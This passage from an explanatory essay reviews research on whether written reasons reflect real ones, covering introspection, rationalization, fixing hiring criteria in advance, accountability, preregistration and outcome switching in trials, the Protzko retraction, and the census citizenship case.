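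These results are compatible with the stocking experiment because the two studies tested knowledge of different things. Morris and colleagues asked about nine attributes that everyone had been reading in a table, while Nisbett and Wilson asked about an influence that nobody had thought relevant. A manager comparing candidates' years of experience, salary demands and references is in much the same position as the people choosing homes, and can probably say fairly accurately which of these counted most. The manager may be less able to report the influence of a candidate's accent, which would not be among the attributes being compared. Morris and colleagues also warn that people may be less accurate about social choices, where they may not want to know or admit their biases.

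The researchers had also told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, though not that they would have to report it. Managers rarely receive that instruction. Accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. People who rated themselves as insightful did no better than others, so a manager's confidence in his or her own insight is a poor guide to whether the note is right.

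### Thinking aloud and explaining oneself

Morris and colleagues collected their reports after the last choice. Researchers can instead have people talk while they are still deciding. In 1980 Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon responded to the general distrust of verbal reports with a theory of when to believe them. When people *think aloud*, they say whatever is passing through their minds, without trying to describe or justify it. Ericsson and Simon argued that this adds little to the work of the task, because speakers only have to voice thoughts they already have. A report made afterwards has to come from memory. People asked for their reasons may never have had them in mind, and then they have to infer them.

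Suppose someone multiplies 27 by 14 while thinking aloud. They might say "two hundred and seventy... four twenty-sevens, a hundred and eight... three seventy-eight". If we ask them to explain each step, they might say that it is easier to split fourteen into ten and four. This justification is sensible, but they may not have thought of it until we asked. Explaining may also lead them to notice a better method or catch a mistake.

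Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best tested this prediction in a 2011 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier experiments. It covered 94 studies and nearly 3,500 people, and compared those who spoke during a task with those who worked in silence. Thinking aloud had practically no effect on how well people did (a correlation of −0.03). Describing or explaining thoughts improved people's performance. Both kinds of speaking tended to slow people down.

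So asking people to explain a decision while they are making it can change the decision, but thinking aloud mostly doesn't. A think-aloud record is therefore useful for finding out how somebody would have decided without an audience. It can also cover the moment of decision, which neither of the manager's notes does. If the manager had talked while reading the applications on Monday, a listener might have heard whether "only two years" came before or after "no".

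Even a perfect recording would leave out influences the manager never put into words, such as the accent. The finding that thinking aloud doesn't disturb performance isn't evidence that the record is complete.

Reports made after the task have more serious problems. A direct comparison published in 1989 found substantial forgetting or fabrication in retrospective reports on every task, and recommended checking the accuracy of such reports case by case instead of relying on a theory. Results from Morris and colleagues suggest that the loss of accuracy can be small when people have made the same kind of choice a hundred times and answer specific questions immediately afterwards.

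Learning the outcome causes further errors. In *'I would not have done that'*, Sawa, Cremer and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 500 people in total. Participants selectively forgot their own unsuccessful guesses within minutes, without realizing it. When they tried to recall a decision, they mixed what they remembered deciding with what they believed they would have decided and what they would decide now. The experiments tested memory of what people had decided, not why. But if people can misremember their decisions within minutes, a manager who has watched the successful candidate do badly for a week may well misremember which doubts came up on Monday.

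### Reasons that become genuine later

People often invent explanations for their actions afterwards, and even come to believe them. *Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2020) suggests that this habit is useful. In Cushman's account, a person acts, then makes up the beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible, and often adopts them. In one experiment he cites, researchers tricked people into thinking they had made an unconscious choice between holidays in Greece and Thailand. Those who thought they had picked Greece began to like Greece more.

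Cushman argues that such an inference can be useful, although this one looks like an error because a choice that never took place is no evidence about Greece. Instincts, habits and social norms also guide what we do, and they often contain good information that we have never reasoned about. His example is an infant who crawls towards a drop and pulls back by instinct. The infant has no belief that heights are dangerous, but if it then concludes from its own behaviour that they are, it has learned something true that it can use in later reasoning. Cushman calls the explanation a "useful fiction" because it attributes the action to a belief that didn't exist at the time.

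His theory therefore gives us no reason to believe that a retrospective explanation states the real reason for an action. He defends such explanations for their effect on later actions. Suppose the manager rejects the applicant because of the accent, writes "too little experience" a week later and comes to believe it. The note is wrong about that decision. But if the manager now starts counting years of experience on every CV, a lack of experience may be the real reason for the next rejection.

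Philosophers have defended similar benefits. Summers (2017) argues in *Post hoc ergo propter hoc* that sincere rationalization helps people work out which reasons are good, because they then feel pressure to act consistently with what they have said. Bortolotti argues in *The Epistemic Benefits of Reason Giving* that people can take responsibility for an attitude by defending it with what they consider their best reasons, even if they don't know how they came to have it. She grants that this does not reveal what caused the attitude.

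Replying to Cushman in *Quantifying the prevalence and adaptiveness of behavioral rationalizations*, Tierney and Uhlmann object that his theory depends on questions researchers have hardly tested, including how common rationalization is. In studies that follow people over time, stated attitudes predict later behaviour far better than past behaviour predicts later attitudes. This suggests that people mostly act on preferences they already have, which would make many of their explanations true.

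Tierney and Uhlmann find some evidence that invented reasons last. In an experiment on moral dilemmas, the race of the people to be sacrificed affected which general moral principle participants endorsed. Participants then applied the same principle to a second dilemma, in which the victims were of a different race. The principle began as a rationalization but influenced judgements on its own by the second dilemma, as Cushman's theory predicts.

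But it grew out of racial bias, and Tierney and Uhlmann doubt that turning a bias into a principle improves anyone's reasoning. In another of their examples, people with negative automatic associations about overweight people were more likely to favour charging overweight employees higher insurance premiums, and justified this by the cost. Tierney and Uhlmann argue that most of these people would want to correct for the bias if they learned of it, and that talking about costs makes it harder for them to find out.

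Cushman allows for such failures, since he claims only that rationalization is beneficial on average. Nobody has measured that average benefit. It presumably depends on what drove the original behaviour, so rationalizing a fear of heights gives an infant a sound belief, but a manager who rationalizes a dislike of an accent ends up with a hiring rule that may be stricter than the job requires.

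## Does fixing the criteria first change a decision?

A manager can tailor a hiring rule to a particular applicant after meeting that person, but not before opening any applications. In their 2005 paper *Constructed Criteria*, the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen tested whether setting the rule first changes who gets the job.

### The streetwise applicant and the educated one

Uhlmann and Cohen asked people to assess an applicant for police chief. Some read about a "streetwise" applicant, who was tough and had worked in rough neighbourhoods but had little formal education. Others read about an "educated" applicant with roughly the opposite strengths. Each description had a man's name for some readers and a woman's for others. The readers also rated how important various qualities were for a police chief.

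Uhlmann and Cohen's participants favoured male applicants by changing the criteria. They gave men and women with the same record similar ratings for each quality, such as toughness, but treated a quality as more important to the job when a male applicant had it. They did not do the same for female applicants. When the job was professor of women's studies, the shift favoured women instead.

This bias would be hard to detect in a single evaluator, because "a police chief needs education" is a respectable reason and the applicant really is educated. It shows only when we compare groups and see that evaluators valued education less when the educated applicant was a woman. The evaluators who shifted their criteria towards men also tended to think of themselves as objective, which suggests that many of them sincerely believed their rationalizations rather than using them as a pretext.

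Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004), in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, reported six studies of the same habit, covering gender and race in hiring and college admissions. In one, men chose between two candidates for a job at a construction company, one with more education and the other with more experience. They tended to prefer the male candidate whichever advantage he had, and gave education more weight when he was the more educated one. Norton and colleagues argue that inflating the value of a favoured candidate's qualifications lets people appear unbiased to themselves as well as to others.

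In their third study, Uhlmann and Cohen had some people commit to hiring criteria before learning whether the applicant for police chief was a man or a woman. People who learned the applicant's gender first favoured the man, but those who had already committed to criteria did not. If people had cited criteria only to justify a preference for men, committing to the criteria early should not have removed that preference. Uhlmann and Cohen therefore concluded that the bias affected decisions partly because people adjusted the criteria.

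### What happened when researchers tried again

These experiments used small samples, and the first of them has not held up well. In *Creative destruction in science*, Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, including Uhlmann, repeated it with many more participants, combining it with an experiment from a 2007 paper by Uhlmann and Cohen. This time the applicant's gender had no overall effect on the criteria. Male evaluators slightly favoured women, by 0.13 standard deviations, and female evaluators had practically no preference (0.02). Of 194 researchers who forecast the results, 184 expected the male evaluators to favour men.

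People still seem to shift their criteria, though the direction has changed. Evaluators who considered themselves especially objective adjusted the job requirements in favour of women. Tierney and colleagues suggest that men who know how such experiments work may overcorrect for fear of looking sexist, though they call their fuller version of this explanation highly speculative.

The team did not repeat the third study, so the project did not retest whether committing to criteria removes a bias against women. But the larger experiment found no overall bias against women for commitment to remove. Uhlmann and Cohen's result is better evidence that commitment *can* work than of how much difference it would make to a manager today.

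Better evidence comes from a large experiment on a different subject, which Charles Ebersole ran in 2019 and Tierney and colleagues reanalysed. Parents and people who expected to become parents read about scientific studies comparing day care with care at home. Some studies had assigned children at random, and others had used statistics to match similar children. People who learned the results straight away tended to reject the method of any study that contradicted what they already believed about child care. As Ebersole had predicted, this tendency disappeared among participants who had to say which method they considered more valid before learning the results.

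Ebersole's participants judged evidence rather than people, but they too could change their standards to suit the result. The experiment could not show whether commitment also restrains wishful thinking, because participants' beliefs influenced them but their wishes did not. An earlier, smaller study had found wishful thinking among people who planned to use day care but believed home care was better. They favoured whichever research method made day care look good. Committing to criteria may do less to restrain a manager who badly wants to hire a friend than one who merely expects men to make better police chiefs.

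### Scoring sheets in an engineering department

Many universities ask hiring committees to score every candidate on a rubric, a sheet of agreed criteria. When Blair-Loy, Mayorova and colleagues (2022) studied one in use, they knew of no earlier research on whether rubrics reduce bias in real hiring, and of only one laboratory study, by Uhlmann and Cohen.

A university engineering department where 18% of the professors were women used a scoring rubric in hiring for four years. Its members scored 62 shortlisted candidates from 0 to 4 on six criteria, including research productivity, teaching ability and overall impression. The department hired eight men and one woman in the eight years before the rubric, and six men and three women in the four years with it.

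The change is in the hoped-for direction, but the numbers are tiny. The department made 18 hires, nine in each period, and four of them were women. Chance alone would put at least three of those four women in the second period about 29% of the time. Blair-Loy and colleagues also note that other things may have changed between the two periods.

The scores themselves are more informative, because the researchers could check the productivity score against each candidate's number of published articles and years since the doctorate. Women received productivity scores 0.36 points lower on average than men with the same number of articles and the same seniority. When the researchers instead used the h-index, which combines output and citations, the gap was about 0.7 points among the candidates with the lowest values, who were mostly junior. Half of the women received at least one negative written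 comment, compared with a quarter of the men. Only 9% of the women received superlatives such as "outstanding", compared with 32% of the men.

The department had fixed its criteria in advance, but bias still affected the scores. Uhlmann and Cohen's participants had read short, clear descriptions, which left them little room to disagree about whether an applicant was educated, while a professor reading a thick file has much more. The rubric prevents that professor from deciding that productivity doesn't matter for this candidate, but not from calling the same list of twelve articles "good" for a woman and "excellent" for a man. Similarly, the manager in our example could commit to "five years in payroll" and then count part-time work only for applicants whose accent the manager prefers.

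The professors could also choose how to combine the six scores. Women and men received similar marks for overall impression, and 47% of the women on the shortlist became finalists, compared with 37% of the men. The researchers suggest that women's higher scores for contributions to diversity may have made up for their lower scores for research. They recommend that departments agree on the weights as well as the criteria, and include at least one criterion they can check against an independent count. They also recommend opening the meeting with everyone's scores and comments, without names. Most of the professors who answered a survey thought this had made the discussion more objective and reduced the influence of whoever spoke first.

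### Impartial exams in Brazil

Mocanu (2023), in *Designing Gender Equity*, studied hiring on a much larger scale, using Brazilian public-sector records from 1980 to 2020. The 1988 constitution required public employers to hire impartially. Federal employers complied immediately, mostly by hiding candidates' names on written exams or adding such exams. The states followed much later, so Mocanu could compare federal and state hiring for the same occupations. The reform reduced the gap between men's and women's chances of getting a federal job by about 44%.

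In this system, managers don't choose the tests, and rules set in advance turn the scores into job offers. This is a stricter commitment than the engineering department's because it also covers the weights. But a fixed formula still passes on any bias in the scores. Where employers had relied on interviews and oral exams alone, men's hiring rate had been almost 17 percentage points higher than women's. In later records, women did as well as men on CVs and anonymous exams but scored about 4 percentage points lower in interviews and other unwritten tests.

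Replacing the interviews with an anonymous written exam narrowed the 17-point gap by 7 points, and keeping the interviews but adding the exam narrowed it by 5.9. But employers who already used both an interview and a written exam saw no improvement when they made the exam anonymous and dropped the interview. Mocanu thinks this is because they lost useful information about individual candidates, and evaluators with less information rely more on assumptions about men and women in general.

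The reform mainly changed what evaluators could see, so it is better evidence about anonymity than about writing criteria first. The two are related, though, because the people who committed early in Uhlmann and Cohen's third study also didn't know the applicant's gender. A manager who writes down "five years in payroll" after seeing the applications has committed to a rule, but could have chosen it to exclude someone.

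### Expecting to be asked

A manager who writes nothing down may still expect to have to explain the decision. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied this kind of *accountability* and found that its effect depends heavily on when people learn they will have to explain themselves.

In an experiment published in 1983, people read the evidence in a murder case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. Some read the incriminating evidence first and others read it last. People gave too much weight to whatever they had read first if they didn't expect to justify their verdict, or if they learned that they would have to only after reading the evidence. People who knew from the start didn't make this mistake. The warning apparently worked by changing how people took in the evidence, so it didn't help once they had formed an impression.

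Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger reported a similar contrast in 1989, when they asked people for their thoughts on controversial political questions. People who had not yet taken a position considered more sides of the question and anticipated objections when they expected to explain themselves to a stranger whose views they didn't know. People who had already committed to a position mostly produced more arguments for it. When people knew the audience's views, they tended to move towards them.

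In a 1999 review of this research, Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thinking only when people learn of it before they form an opinion and don't know what the audience thinks. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and is more interested in how people decided than in what.

A manager who knows before reading job applications that the personnel office will want a reason for every rejection will probably read them more carefully. If the manager learns this only after privately deciding to reject an applicant, he or she will probably just write a better defence of the same decision.

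Even when people are warned beforehand that they will have to explain a judgement, the warning can make the judgement worse. In another 1989 paper, Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict a student's grades from useful information, such as hours of study, mixed with irrelevant details. The irrelevant details made people's predictions less extreme than the useful information justified, and the effect was stronger in people who expected to explain their predictions. They seem to have tried harder to use everything they were given.

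In practice, decision-makers usually know their audience's views. Mocanu found that the same male evaluators in Brazil gave women relatively higher interview scores when more of their colleagues on the committee were women, and argues that the men had more to lose by expressing a bias. Pressure from the audience made scoring fairer here, but a manager whose boss dislikes foreign accents would face pressure to score less fairly.

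### When giving reasons makes the choice worse

Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler showed in 1991 that listing reasons can make people's judgments worse. Students tasted five strawberry jams that experts had ranked for a consumer magazine. Those who simply rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.55. For students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, the average correlation was only 0.11. In a second experiment, students who analysed their reasons were less likely to choose the college courses that earlier students had rated highly.

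Wilson and Schooler propose that people write down the reasons that come easily to mind and sound plausible, then adjust their preferences to match. People may find it easier to say that a jam is lumpy than to say what is good about its taste, so they give lumpiness more weight than it deserves.

Agreeing with experts about jam may not make a student's preference better. Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine avoided this problem in 1999 by asking basketball fans to predict the winners of actual games. Fans who analysed their reasons before predicting were less accurate. But John McMackin and Paul Slovic found in 2000 that the effect depends on the task. Giving reasons made people worse at guessing how much others would like an advertisement, which people normally do by intuition. It also made them better at estimating unfamiliar facts, which they can reason out step by step.

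Hiring involves both kinds of judgement. A manager who commits to "five years in payroll" may pass over someone whose patience with upset employees is obvious in conversation but hard to put on a form. However, a dislike of someone's accent can feel much like a good hunch about their patience. Relying on written reasons weakens the influence of both, so whether it improves the decision depends on which was influencing the manager more. Structure seems to help in job interviews generally: Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated in 2022 that interviews with fixed questions and scoring correlated 0.42 with later job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured ones.

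### Revealing a reason and making it count

Suppose an applicant's accent would have put the manager off, but the manager had already written "five years in payroll", felt bound by it, and rejected the applicant for having only two. The note then gives the real reason, because writing it changed how the manager decided. It is not evidence of how the manager would have decided without it.

Writing a reason first can reveal a consideration that would have influenced the choice anyway, or it can change which consideration decides the choice. To distinguish these effects, researchers need a comparison group that isn't asked for reasons beforehand. Wilson and Schooler had such a group, and its preferences differed from those of the people who gave reasons, so writing reasons changed some preferences. Uhlmann and Cohen's third study and Ebersole's experiment also suggest that the decision changed,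 because people who committed to criteria early judged differently from people who didn't.

In the studies of homes and films by Morris and colleagues, people gave fairly accurate reports of their reasons only after the last choice, so the reports revealed those reasons without influencing the choices. Thinking aloud also comes close to doing this.

None of the commitment experiments proves that people went on to decide by the criteria they had written down. In Uhlmann and Cohen's study, the applicant's gender stopped affecting the group's decisions, but something other than the stated criteria might have replaced it. To show that the criteria did, a researcher would have to vary the applicants' qualifications after people had committed, and check whether each person's decisions followed their own list.

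A reader who only wants to know whether a note is true doesn't need to know which effect occurred. If writing a reason early makes people act on it, more early notes will be true, which raises the odds the reader starts with before applying the likelihood ratio. The distinction does matter to an employer who suspects that the manager is put off by accents, because decisions made under a written rule may look fair while the dislike remains. The employer would learn more from the decisions the manager made before anyone required a rule.

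## What changed when researchers had to state their plans in advance?

Many medical researchers now have to put their plans in a public registry, which dates each entry and keeps the earlier versions, whereas a manager's note usually stays in the manager's own files. *Preregistration* means recording a study's hypotheses and analysis plan in this way before anyone knows the results. Without it, researchers can change their stated aim to fit the results, as a manager can with an open file. If they expected a drug to prevent strokes, but it only lowered blood pressure, they can write the paper as if they had been testing a blood pressure drug.

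The psychologist Norbert Kerr named this habit in *HARKing* (1998), short for "hypothesizing after the results are known". He defined it as presenting a hypothesis based on one's results as if one had held it all along, so researchers who write "we noticed this afterwards" are not HARKing. Kerr's survey data suggested that at least some forms were common and that many people disapproved of them. *When Does HARKing Hurt?* also counts two less obvious forms: searching the literature for a hypothesis that fits the results, and leaving out an original hypothesis that failed.

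### Picking the best of fourteen outcomes

Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers compare patients who took it with patients who didn't. By the usual standard, they call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large at most 5% of the time. Half of these chance differences make the drug look helpful, so researchers who measure one outcome have a 2.5% chance of a false success. If they measure *k* independent outcomes and report whichever looks best, the chance is 1 − 0.975^*k*.

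| Outcomes to choose from | Chance that a useless drug seems to help with at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 14 | 30% |
| 20 | 40% |

Fourteen is realistic, since researchers planned about that many outcomes on average in the 67 trials described below. The formula assumes that the outcomes are independent. In practice they often occur together, as heart attacks and deaths do, which lowers the chance. But researchers can raise the chance by combining several outcomes into one or by relaxing the standard for significance.

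Suppose a drug that works has an 80% chance of showing a benefit on the one outcome the researchers named in advance, and a drug that doesn't work has a 2.5% chance. A benefit on that outcome is then 32 times as likely if the drug works (0.8 / 0.025), which raises a 50% probability that it works to 97%. If the researchers could choose from fourteen outcomes, a drug that doesn't work has about a 30% chance of showing a benefit on at least one. Finding a benefit is then at most about 3.3 times as likely if the drug works (1 / 0.3), which raises the probability to 77% at most. A reader who sees only "the drug reduced strokes" can't tell which calculation applies.

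### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the U.S. National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the *primary outcome*, the measure meant to decide whether the treatment worked. Only two of the 25 trials published from 2000 onwards (8%) did. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, were entered in the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov before publication.

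Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose which outcome to count, they might have reported success in nearly half of the trials. Of the earlier papers, 23% didn't identify a primary outcome.

Kaplan and Irvin also considered other explanations. The later trials were about as likely as the earlier ones to compare the treatment with a placebo (64% and 60%), so the choice of comparison doesn't seem to explain the drop. Unpublished failures probably mattered little, because researchers publish nearly all trials of this size. But ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Because there were so few trials and so many changes around 2000, Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused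 the drop.

The outcomes had changed too. In Kaplan and Irvin's list, about ten of the 17 early successes were on measurements such as blood pressure, body weight or the width of an artery. Only four of the later trials had a primary outcome of this kind. Most of the others counted deaths, heart attacks or similar events, which are harder to prevent than measurements are to change. This doesn't explain the whole drop, because the success rate still fell from about half to one in 21 among the trials that counted such events.

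A success rate of 8% is low even for very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covers 120 very large trials from many areas of medicine, of which 33 (28%) favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that these heart treatments may have been unusually unpromising, regardless of any effect registration had.

Twelve of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 1997, the year of the law that created ClinicalTrials.gov, so those researchers cannot have registered a plan there before they started. An entry made partway through a trial can stop researchers from switching outcomes when they write up the results, but it is weak evidence of why they chose those outcomes.

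### When a journal accepts the plan

Some psychology journals go further than a registry by publishing *registered reports*. Reviewers judge the plan before the researchers collect any data, and the journal agrees to publish the study whatever the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

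It is hard to believe that honest tests would succeed 96% of the time. Even if every hypothesis were true and every study had a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, only 90% would succeed. Scheel and colleagues think registered reports plausibly reduce both journals' preference for positive results and practices that make false positives more common.

Only the second of these has much to do with when researchers state their hypotheses. If a scientist predicts an effect, fails to find it and doesn't publish the study, the published record looks too successful even though nobody has misreported a hypothesis. Suppose ordinary researchers tested equally good hypotheses and 44 out of every 100 succeeded. About 54 of the 56 failures would have to go unpublished for this alone to produce a literature with 96% successes. That seems extreme, so researchers were probably also adjusting their hypotheses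 or analyses, but we can't tell from the comparison how much each problem contributed.

Researchers may also choose registered reports for different questions. Someone who doubts a famous finding has a good reason to test it in a format that guarantees publication, and such tests will fail more often. In 2019, Schäfer and Schwarz compared preregistered psychology papers of all kinds with papers that weren't preregistered and found a smaller gap, with 64% positive results against 79%. The gap may be smaller partly because most preregistrations, unlike registered reports, carry no promise of publication.

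### Departures that nobody mentions

A plan restrains researchers only if somebody compares it with the published paper. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this in *COMPare* for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They looked for the last plan dated before each trial began, listed its outcomes, and checked whether the paper reported them. They counted a declared change as correct reporting, because researchers often have good reasons to change a plan.

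The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the planned secondary ones. Thirteen trials left out at least one primary outcome altogether. On average, each paper also contained 5.4 new outcomes that its authors didn't identify as new. Authors identified only about 14% of their additions as new.

By this standard, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) needed a correction. That figure overstates the problem for a reader who mainly wants to know whether a treatment works, because a missing secondary outcome counts the same as a switched primary one. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it didn't affect the main results. The *New England Journal of Medicine* said it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report.

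Some departures are innocent, for example when a measurement turns out to be impractical. But a 2015 review of 27 earlier studies, cited by Goldacre and colleagues, found that the median share of trials with a discrepancy in their primary outcomes was 31%. Eight of those studies checked how the switches affected statistical significance, and in half the trials the switch favoured a significant result. The reviewers thought this was probably an underestimate, because they often couldn't see all the outcomes that researchers had measured.

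Goldacre and colleagues added two outcomes to their own study after planning it, but they said so in the paper, so readers can take the additions into account. The larger difficulty is that each trial took them between one and seven hours to check. They sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. Two of the five journals rejected every letter.

The fact that a trial was registered therefore doesn't mean that the paper follows the registered plan. Similarly, in the manager's case, someone could know that the personnel office has Tuesday's note without knowing whether it gives the same reason as the letter the applicant received.

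### The Protzko retraction

In November 2023, John Protzko and colleagues published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Four laboratories had each contributed four new findings, tested them again in large samples, and repeated one another's tests. The repeat tests gave a significant result in the expected direction 86% of the time. When one laboratory repeated another's test, the effect averaged 97% of its original size. The researchers concluded that these results justified confidence in practices such as preregistration and large samples.

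By comparison, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports successful replications for about 49% of 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Prominent advocates of preregistration, including Brian Nosek, helped write the 2023 paper. Nosek heads the Center for Open Science, a non-profit organisation that runs a widely used registry. In *The reforms are working*, the organisation presented the paper as a sign that such reforms were on the right track.

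The paper stated that "all confirmatory tests, replications and analyses were preregistered", both for the individual studies and for the project as a whole. In *Of course its preregistered. Just give me a sec*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2023) looked through the project's public files and found two analysis plans. The 2018 plan covered an analysis that ended up in the paper's appendix, and the 2019 plan covered exploratory analyses that the paper didn't include. Neither appeared to describe the main analysis of replicability, and the files containing that analysis dated from about a year after the second plan.

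In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer pointed out that the project was originally meant to test whether merely studying an effect makes it shrink, a possibility one of its authors had proposed. The laboratories found no such decline, and most of that result went into the supplement. The published paper didn't explain the original hypothesis.

Center for Open Science's *The decline effect* openly describes how the project grew out of a 2012 meeting with researchers who study extrasensory perception. Reviewers of an earlier version had also found the discussion of decline confusing, which was a less suspicious reason to move it. But someone who read only the paper would have thought that replicability had been the planned question from the beginning.

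The choice of analysis mattered because "replicability" has several possible definitions. Bak-Coleman and Devezer noted that the 86% included laboratories repeating their own findings. A repeat also counted as a success if it was significant in the predicted direction, whether or not it agreed with the earlier test. As with the fourteen outcomes, nobody can tell without a dated plan whether the authors settled on this definition before or after seeing what it would show.

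The journal retracted the paper in September 2024, after an investigation of more than seven months. Hullman (2024), in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, quotes the retraction notice, which cites the missing preregistration and the "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data", among other concerns. The journal had asked Hullman to review the case after she criticized the paper publicly, so she is not a neutral witness. She also reports that she could find preregistrations for only a handful of the pilot studies, although the paper said all pilots required them.

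Hill (2024) reports in *Science paper about importance of scientific rigor retracted* that the authors wrote in reply, "We are embarrassed by our elementary errors." According to Hullman, they attributed the retraction to mistakenly saying they had preregistered a few of the main analyses. She thinks this leaves out other misstatements, including those about the pilots. The dated files can't settle that disagreement because they show that the plans lacked the main analysis, but not whether the authors knew this when they wrote that everything was preregistered.

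The 16 findings may well hold up despite the retraction. But the project couldn't show that rigorous practices were responsible for its results, because it had no comparison group of laboratories working without them.

The episode still gives some support to preregistration. In *The preregistration halo*, Collins writes that the authors could choose from many analyses and that a real preregistration might have constrained their choice. The public files also let outsiders check a claim about timing that the paper's reviewers had apparently accepted.

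### Poor plans and sound surprises

Critics of preregistration point out that researchers can carefully follow a bad plan. The statistician Andrew Gelman, commenting on Hullman's account, argued that preregistration can improve good science but can't rescue a study with weak theory or poor measurements. One of the heart trials, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, shows how much the choice of measurement can matter. Researchers gave heart patients drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, and found that more of the treated patients died or had a cardiac arrest. If they had registered "fewer irregular heartbeats" as their primary outcome and reported it faithfully, the drugs would have looked like a success.

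Critics also argue that an unplanned finding can still be true. In *The Costs of HARKing*, Rubin (2022) reviews Kerr's claims that the practice causes twelve harms. He argues that each claim is misconceived, blames HARKing for a harm with some other cause, lacks evidence, or fails to account for what readers and reviewers can check for themselves. In his view, it is too early to blame HARKing for low replication rates. If the data and materials are public, a reader can look at the other outcomes and judge how well the hypothesis fits, regardless of when the researchers thought of it.

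This is a good argument where the materials are public. But Goldacre and colleagues could find a pre-trial protocol for only 29 of their 67 trials, and readers can't tell from even a complete dataset which hypotheses the researchers considered and dropped. Kerr himself left open whether HARKing does more harm than good.

Defenders of preregistration mostly accept that it can't improve a bad measurement. According to Gelman, they reply that it is a tool for a specific problem. Researchers may still report an unplanned result as long as they say it was unplanned, and somebody can then test it on new patients.

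The Coronary Drug Project, published in 1975, tested niacin, a vitamin that changes the levels of fats in the blood, and found no reduction in deaths during its planned follow-up. A later follow-up that wasn't in the original plan found that patients who had taken niacin were significantly less likely to have died. That might have been a real benefit that took years to appear, or a chance result from looking again. In 2011 a registered trial called AIM-HIGH tested niacin on new patients and found no benefit on its primary outcome. But these patients were also taking statins, which weren't available in the 1970s, so niacin may have helped the earlier patients but added little to the effect of statins.

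## When is a reason written beforehand still not the real one?

A trial registry can show that researchers wrote down their plan before they had results to fit it to. Officials usually know their decision long before they announce it, so a document written before the announcement is much weaker evidence. In two American court cases, the government had written its explanations before it acted, and emails and sworn testimony later showed how officials had come to write them.

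### The census question

In March 2018 the US Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship. He said the Justice Department wanted the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, a 1965 law against racial discrimination in voting. The department had asked for the question more than three months before his decision. The Supreme Court's opinion in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) and the evidence in the case give a longer history of the decision.

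| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late February 2017 | Ross takes office. About a week later, he starts work on adding a citizenship question. |
| 2 May 2017 | He emails his staff to ask why nobody has acted on his "months old request". |
| Spring and summer 2017 | His policy director looks for an agency that will ask for the question. He tries the Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department office that runs the immigration courts, without success. |
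| Around September 2017 | Ross contacts the Attorney General, Jeff Sessions. The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division then takes an interest. |
| 12 December 2017 | The Justice Department sends a letter requesting the question and citing the Voting Rights Act. |
| 26 March 2018 | Ross issues his decision memorandum and gives the request as his reason. |
| 21 June 2018 | With lawsuits under way, Ross adds a memo saying that he had been considering the question since early 2017, and that he and his staff had asked whether the Justice Department would request it. |
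| 27 June 2019 | The Supreme Court rules. |

The Justice Department's December letter, which requested a citizenship question on the census to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, came before Commerce Secretary Ross announced the question. But Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, found that Ross had been determined to add it since he took office, and that nothing showed him thinking about the Act when he began. Ross's policy director didn't know why Ross wanted the question and saw it as his job to find the best rationale. He first sought requests from two agencies that don't enforce the Act.

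Commerce staff and advisers had also contributed heavily to the letter, so its support for Ross's decision was less independent than it looked. The Justice Department then turned down the Census Bureau's offer to discuss other ways of getting the data. If the department had needed better citizenship data, it would presumably have wanted to hear about them.

In the census citizenship question case, Chief Justice Roberts accepted that officials may arrive with policies already in mind, sound out other agencies and ask lawyers to find a legal basis. He also thought the decision could be defended on the evidence Commerce Secretary Ross had. A law firm's summary, Gibson Dunn's *Department of Commerce v. New York, No. 18-966* (2019), describes the stated reason as "reasonable and reasonably explained". The majority rejected that reason because it was the only one Ross gave and, according to the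 passage reproduced in LexisNexis' *Ross' Rationale for Census Citizenship Question 'Contrived'* (2019), it "seems to have been contrived".

The majority didn't say what Ross's real reason was. NWPB's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question Blocked For Now From 2020 Census* reports that, shortly before the ruling, the challengers asked the justices to send the case back if necessary so that a lower court could consider new evidence against the government's account. The majority reached its conclusion without that evidence. We can have good grounds for thinking a stated reason isn't genuine without knowing the real one. If the manager in our example had asked three colleagues to complain about an applicant before one agreed, we would distrust the complaint even if we had never heard about the accent.

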